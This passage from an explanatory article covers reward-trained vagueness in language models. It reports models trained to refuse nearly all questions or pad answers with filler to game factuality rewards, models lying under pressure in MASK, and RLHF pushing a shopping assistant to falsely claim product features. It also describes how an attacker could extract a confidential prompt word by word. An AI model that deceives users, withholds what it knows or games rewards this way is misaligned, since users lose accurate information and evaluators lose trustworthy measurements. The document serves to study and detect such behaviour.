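| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

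No method gave a substantial improvement here, on a set of general factual requests, or on two sets of short questions. The only two statistically significant gains were in FAITH's precision on relevant claims and in FactGRPO's F1, which rose 1.7 points. The F1 gain stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues recalculated the expected number of claims. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 points and FactGRPO by about 18.

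### One-word answers, refusals and filler

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing. Its first training stage trains the model to imitate the short gold answers of question-answering datasets, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Reinforcement learning did not restore the length. The measured precision of very short answers also depends on how evaluators score answers without claims. On the general factual requests, FAITH scored 10.1% when these answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

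KnowRL's reward favours refusing whenever the model's confidence is below 2/3, and in four of the training runs in its original set-up, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth run, which used the paper's preliminary training and its lower learning rate, kept refusals at 0.2%. But that run's average reward was about −0.64, which is less than it would have earned by refusing every question. These settings seem to have kept refusals low by preventing the model from finding the behaviour that the reward favours.

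FactGRPO's reward gives high scores to filler, as the formula suggests. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. A request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. Amatya and colleagues had left the relevance term out of that run, but adding it made no measurable difference. The judge preferred about a third of the new answers, so the term contributed only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

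About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the share was as high as 46% for the other models that wrote long answers. This shows that the reward fails to discourage filler, but it is weaker evidence that the training caused the filler.

For the models that answered at length, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 11 to 15 points on general requests and by 4 to 7 points on biographies. It also reversed the order of FactGRPO and the untrained model. On general requests, FactGRPO went from slightly more precise than the untrained model (62.4% against 61.8%) to slightly less precise (47.1% against 49.1%). On biographies, it went from just below the untrained model to just above it.

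The filter probably removes too much. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. In the same check, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

Changing the evidence had a larger effect than changing the training method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. With Wikipedia as the evidence, FactGRPO also scored significantly higher than the untrained model.

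### How far the failed reproductions go

Amatya and colleagues tested one small model, trained each version once, and updated only a small set of added weights. A larger model or a longer run might do better. FactGRPO's training lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, so its results are weak evidence of what the full procedure would achieve.

The common test also departed from FLAME's main principle. The training examples for factual requests came from Llama 2 70B, not from Llama 3.1 8B, the model being trained, and may have contained facts that the smaller model did not know. KnowRL's poor biographies are less surprising than FAITH's, because KnowRL's reward was designed for short questions, while FAITH presents its method as a general one.

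## Telling strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty

Training can make a model's answers shorter or less specific, but a reader who sees only the year "1879" cannot tell whether the model could have given the exact date. To distinguish strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty, an evaluator has to establish what else the model could have answered and what advantage it got from leaving that out.

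### Why exact claims lose credibility

Economists began to analyse this kind of vagueness formally in the early 1980s. Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into a fund. The right share, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the client wants to invest x. The adviser earns a commission, so wants the client to invest x + 1/20. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the client can't check what the adviser says and the adviser faces no direct penalty for any statement.

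If the client believed exact figures, an adviser who knew that x was 0.50 would say 0.55. A client who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the adviser a reason to say 0.60, so no exact figure is credible.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in any equilibrium, where neither speaker nor listener gains by changing strategy, the speaker in effect divides the possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

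The boundaries between the intervals follow from the adviser's temptation to exaggerate. Assume that each person's loss is the square of the distance between the amount invested and the amount they wanted. A client who learns only the interval then invests its midpoint. An adviser whose x lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so the adviser's preferred amount must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the bias is b, this means

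aᵢ + b = ½[(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of 1/20, the difference is 0.2. Three intervals of length d, d + 0.2 and d + 0.4 add up to 1 if d is about 0.133. Four intervals would add up to 4d + 1.2, which is more than 1, so at most three messages are possible.

| Message | Right share | Client invests | Bits |
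|---|---|---|---|
| A small share | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
| A moderate share | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| A large share | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

The adviser knows x exactly in every row, so none of this vagueness comes from doubt. The message is vaguest for the highest values of x because the adviser wants to exaggerate upward.

Heller (2026) explains in *Cheap talk and strategic communication* that a larger bias destroys more information. In this example, a bias of 1/100 allows up to seven messages, while a bias of 1/4 or more allows only one, which tells the client nothing. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the extreme case with a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They would all claim to be good, so the firm would learn nothing.

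The adviser loses from this vagueness too. With three messages, the average loss is 0.016 for the client and 0.018 for the adviser. If the adviser could make a binding promise to give exact figures, the client's loss would fall to 0 and the adviser's to 0.0025. The adviser in this theory is vague because nobody would believe anything more exact. A model in training can become vague simply because the grader gives the vague answer a higher score.

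### What silence reveals when listeners can check

The result changes if listeners can verify claims. Grossman and Milgrom each published a paper in 1981 on speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with cheap talk.

Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can show a certificate of quality or say nothing. If buyers value a product without a certificate at the average, 3, sellers of quality 4 and 5 will show theirs. The average of the rest is then 2, so sellers of quality 3 show theirs, followed by sellers of quality 2. In the end only the worst sellers stay silent, and buyers know it. The same reasoning works against vague claims. If a seller proves only that the quality is "at least 2", a sceptical buyer assumes it is 2.

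The argument requires buyers to know that every seller has a certificate. Suppose half the sellers never had their product tested. Their products have an average quality of 3, and they can only stay silent. Sellers who know that their quality is 1 or 2 can now hide among them. Buyers who understand the situation value a silent seller's product at 2.57, so a seller of quality 3 still shows a certificate, but sellers of quality 1 and 2 do not. About 29% of the silent sellers are hiding a result. This hurts the untested sellers, because buyers value their products at less than 3.

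Real listeners are often less sceptical than these buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react. On average, those expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers did not lower their estimates enough when a sender stayed silent. A VoxEU column on such findings concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

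These theories and experiments concern people and firms, but a chatbot user is in a similar position to a buyer who doesn't know which sellers have certificates. The user will rarely learn what a vague answer left out.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against evasive answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and rejects "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people. This definition depends on the motive, so the same wording is acceptable from a model that has nothing firmer to say.

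Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A good answer
2. A refusal
3. A lie of omission
4. A lie of commission, meaning an intentionally untrue statement
5. Revealing confidential information

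In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. A reply that breaks the rules describes the square's cultural importance and the 1949 declaration of the People's Republic there, but leaves out the 1989 massacre. The reply contains specific, true claims, so a measure of specificity or factual precision could give it a high score. It is uninformative only relative to what the user presumably wanted to know.

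OpenAI also objected to false balance. When asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a model should say yes rather than call it a complex question with many perspectives.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Honesty and transparency are now one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), they include being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

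### Testing for withheld knowledge

An evaluator can test whether a model could have given a more detailed answer, though not observe its motive for leaving the detail out. One test compares the detail in its ordinary answers with the detail it gives consistently when a prompt demands it. Suppose a model normally replies "1879", but gives 14 March 1879 in 19 of 20 samples when told to give a full date. This suggests it could have included the day and month in its ordinary answer. The samples have to come from the more demanding prompt, because a model that has learned to be vague may give only the year in all 20 ordinary samples, which an evaluator could mistake for ignorance.

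Agreement among samples can also come from a repeated mistake, so the evaluator should check that the details the model left out are correct. Even if they are, the model may have given only the year because the first prompt didn't ask for more. Over many questions, the evaluator can compare the model with fixed coarsening, such as reducing every answer to the year. A model that does no better than this is not fitting its detail to what it knows.

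Asking a follow-up question takes less work. After the model answers "1879", the evaluator asks for the exact day without suggesting one. Very few correct answers will be lucky, since a random guess within the right year succeeds about once in 365 times. Luck explains more of them when the follow-up asks for something easier to guess, such as a country.

The accuracy of the follow-up answers also indicates whether the first answer was too vague. With the earlier information values for dates and a penalty of 1 for errors, giving the day scores higher on average than giving only the year if the day would be right in more than 77% of the cases where the year is right. If the follow-up answers are right more often than that, the model gave less detail than the score justified. If they are right only 30% of the time, stopping at the year was sensible.

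A good result here can also have an innocent explanation. The second question makes it clear that the person wants the day, so the model may spend longer on it or look it up. A poor result doesn't prove that the model lacked the answer either, because a model that withheld it the first time can do so again.

An evaluator can also raise the reward for detail. A model that doesn't know the day of an event can only guess it, so the details it adds will often be wrong. If the model knew the day but was withholding it, the added details will mostly be right.

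The earlier TruthRL experiment allows a rough version of this test for abstention. About 60% of the answers gained by lowering the confidence threshold from 3/4 to 1/2 were right, compared with about 16% of those gained by lowering it from 1/2 to 0. These are net differences between separately trained models, but they are close to what we would expect from a calibrated model. If such a model abstains when its confidence is between 1/2 and 3/4, the answers it withholds would be right 50% to 75% of the time.

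A model is not necessarily evasive just because its behaviour changes when the reward changes. If the evaluator has stated the penalty for errors, a model that gives less detail under a high penalty is following instructions. The loss of detail is more worrying if nobody intended the reward to favour vagueness, or if the model withholds details that are almost always right.

The last test keeps the model's knowledge the same and changes the topic, the audience or the consequences of an honest answer. Honest uncertainty about a product's features should not depend on whether the answer will disappoint the customer. This test comes closest to detecting a motive, but it works only if the model is equally well informed in both conditions.

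### Evasion under pressure

The MASK benchmark, which compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, can serve as a test of this kind. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure MASK uses. In one, the model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. In another, the model has already said something false and may stand by it. A third gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. Prompts of this third type need no neutral question, because the evaluator knows what information the model had.

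For the other types, Ren and colleagues asked the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the replies were inconsistent, the researchers recorded the model as having no belief. A language model then judged whether each reply under pressure took a clear position. "All scientific evidence indicates" counted as clear, while "some people say" did not. On 150 examples, the automated procedure matched hand-assigned labels 86.4% of the time.

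A model that answers neutral questions consistently but avoids the point under pressure is probably withholding what it would otherwise say. Ren and colleagues recorded such cases as "evasive under pressure", but their main chart combines them with refusals and cases where the model had no belief. The combined share is therefore an upper limit on withheld knowledge.

The models, all leading systems of early 2025, lied at widely different rates. xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 44.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so having more knowledge evidently did not make the models more likely to state it.

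These rates do not count evasion as lying, and evasion may even be the better response to some of the prompts. If a user asks for a press statement containing a false statistic, omitting the statistic is less harmful than including it, though the model would be more open if it also explained why.

### Uncertainty about unwelcome facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a setting closer to the economists' examples. The model acts as a shopping assistant for a customer who wants a certain feature but can see only the products' prices. The assistant may also have information about the features.

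Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions, in which the assistant's information showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or didn't mention it. They then compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here trained them for the user's immediate satisfaction. A second language model judged whether the assistant said the product had the feature, said it didn't, or was unsure. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

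| Feature | Claimed, before | Claimed, after | Unsure, before | Unsure, after | Denied, before | Denied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was three times as likely to sound unsure when the feature was absent as when it was present, although it had the answer in both cases. The three versions were equally common, so about 36% of its uncertain replies came when it had the information. An evaluator who saw only the replies could not have distinguished these from the uncertain replies it gave when it lacked the information.

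The model reversed the facts in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent, compared with 3.7% where it was present. This looks as if the model was avoiding bad news, but it may just have been worse at recognizing that a feature was absent. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking the same model neutral questions about the same product information.

After RLHF, the assistant sounded unsure much less often, even when the product lacked the feature. Pressure to please the customer had led it to replace most of its uncertainty, honest or not, with false claims that the product had the feature. Counting only evasive replies would therefore make the assistant look more forthcoming after training. The training had a narrower aim than that of most commercial assistants, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

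Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. They estimated its belief p, between 0 and 1, from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. If y is 1 when the model claims a statement is true and 0 when it claims the statement is false, their *Bullshit Index* is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because lies depend on beliefs too, but r is then negative.

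RLHF reduced the association between the assistant's information and its claims from 0.575 to 0.269, where 1 is perfect. The model's estimated beliefs did not deteriorate to the same extent, so it seems to have become less committed to reporting them. The index can't measure vagueness directly because its claim variable, y, has no value when a reply avoids taking a position.

### Judging weasel words

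Liang and colleagues also looked for *weasel words*, which they define as ambiguous expressions that avoid specificity or responsibility, such as "many experts say". One model wrote that studies suggest a product "may" help "in some cases". *Paltering* means misleading people with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Paltering can involve exact figures, so a measure of specificity would not detect it.

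The BullshitEval benchmark has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, some of which have information that the user lacks. The study also used existing prompts about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the evasive or misleading forms in the replies. Weasel words were the most common form in the political replies. Asking models to reason step by step increased paltering and empty rhetoric, while presenting the assistant as an agent acting for someone else increased all the forms studied.

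The labels are less certain than the benchmark's size suggests. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, agreement between individuals was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. The judge therefore seems reliable for blatant examples, though many examples are less obvious.

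A label based on wording also can't establish that a model is hiding something, because a phrase like "may help in some cases" can accurately summarize mixed evidence or understate a large, consistent effect. Political questions add another difficulty, since many have no factual answer and developers often want their models to stay neutral. Vague replies about well-documented facts, such as those refuting a conspiracy theory, are better evidence of evasion than vague replies about the right level of tax.

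### Good reasons to say less

A model can give the right answer without saying everything it knows. Often the person doesn't need the extra detail. If they ask only for the year of Einstein's birth, Grice's maxim of quantity favours leaving out the day and month. When an action has many possible side effects, OpenAI's 2025 rules told models to summarise the main points first and give the full list on request. In both cases, a follow-up question would show that the model knew more than it said, even though it hadn't withheld anything the person wanted.

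A model may also be vague because of who might be asking. A speaker on an OpenAI podcast described a child asking ChatGPT whether Santa Claus is real. The model gave a slightly vague answer, which the speaker considered correct under the Model Spec because the user might be a child. A test for vagueness that varies with the topic or audience would correctly flag this reply as vague for reasons other than uncertainty.

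Privacy and safety are stronger reasons, because a true detail can do harm. The earlier penalty formula, P × I − λ(1 − P), deducts points only for false answers. An evaluator could add a cost H for the harm that a correct detail would do:

P × (I − H) − λ(1 − P)

Suppose a stranger asks where a private person lives, and the model is certain of both the street and the city. If naming the street has an information value of 1 and a harm of 2, that answer scores −1. If naming the city has an information value of 0.5 and does no harm, that answer scores 0.5. Without the harm term H, the evaluator would treat the city as too vague an answer.

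A model can usually protect such information openly by saying that it won't give the street. The reader then knows that the model chose to withhold the detail and wasn't simply unsure of it. OpenAI follows the same principle when it ranks refusals above lies of omission.

But a refusal can reveal a secret if the model refuses only when someone has guessed it correctly. OpenAI pointed out that an attacker could reconstruct a confidential instruction this way, one word at a time. Its 2025 rules therefore required models to refuse in the same way whatever the secret was, or, if even that would reveal something, to answer as if they did not know. In one example, a user asks whether a model recognises part of its own confidential instructions. The approved reply, which OpenAI labelled a lie of omission, is that the words could be the start of a phrase or part of a quotation.

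OpenAI limited this exception to hazardous information and explicitly confidential instructions, and expected it to apply very rarely. In those cases the reply is supposed to be indistinguishable from honest ignorance, so a follow-up question should not reveal whether the model is withholding something. An evaluator who knows which facts are protected can leave questions about them out of the test, but an ordinary user can't.
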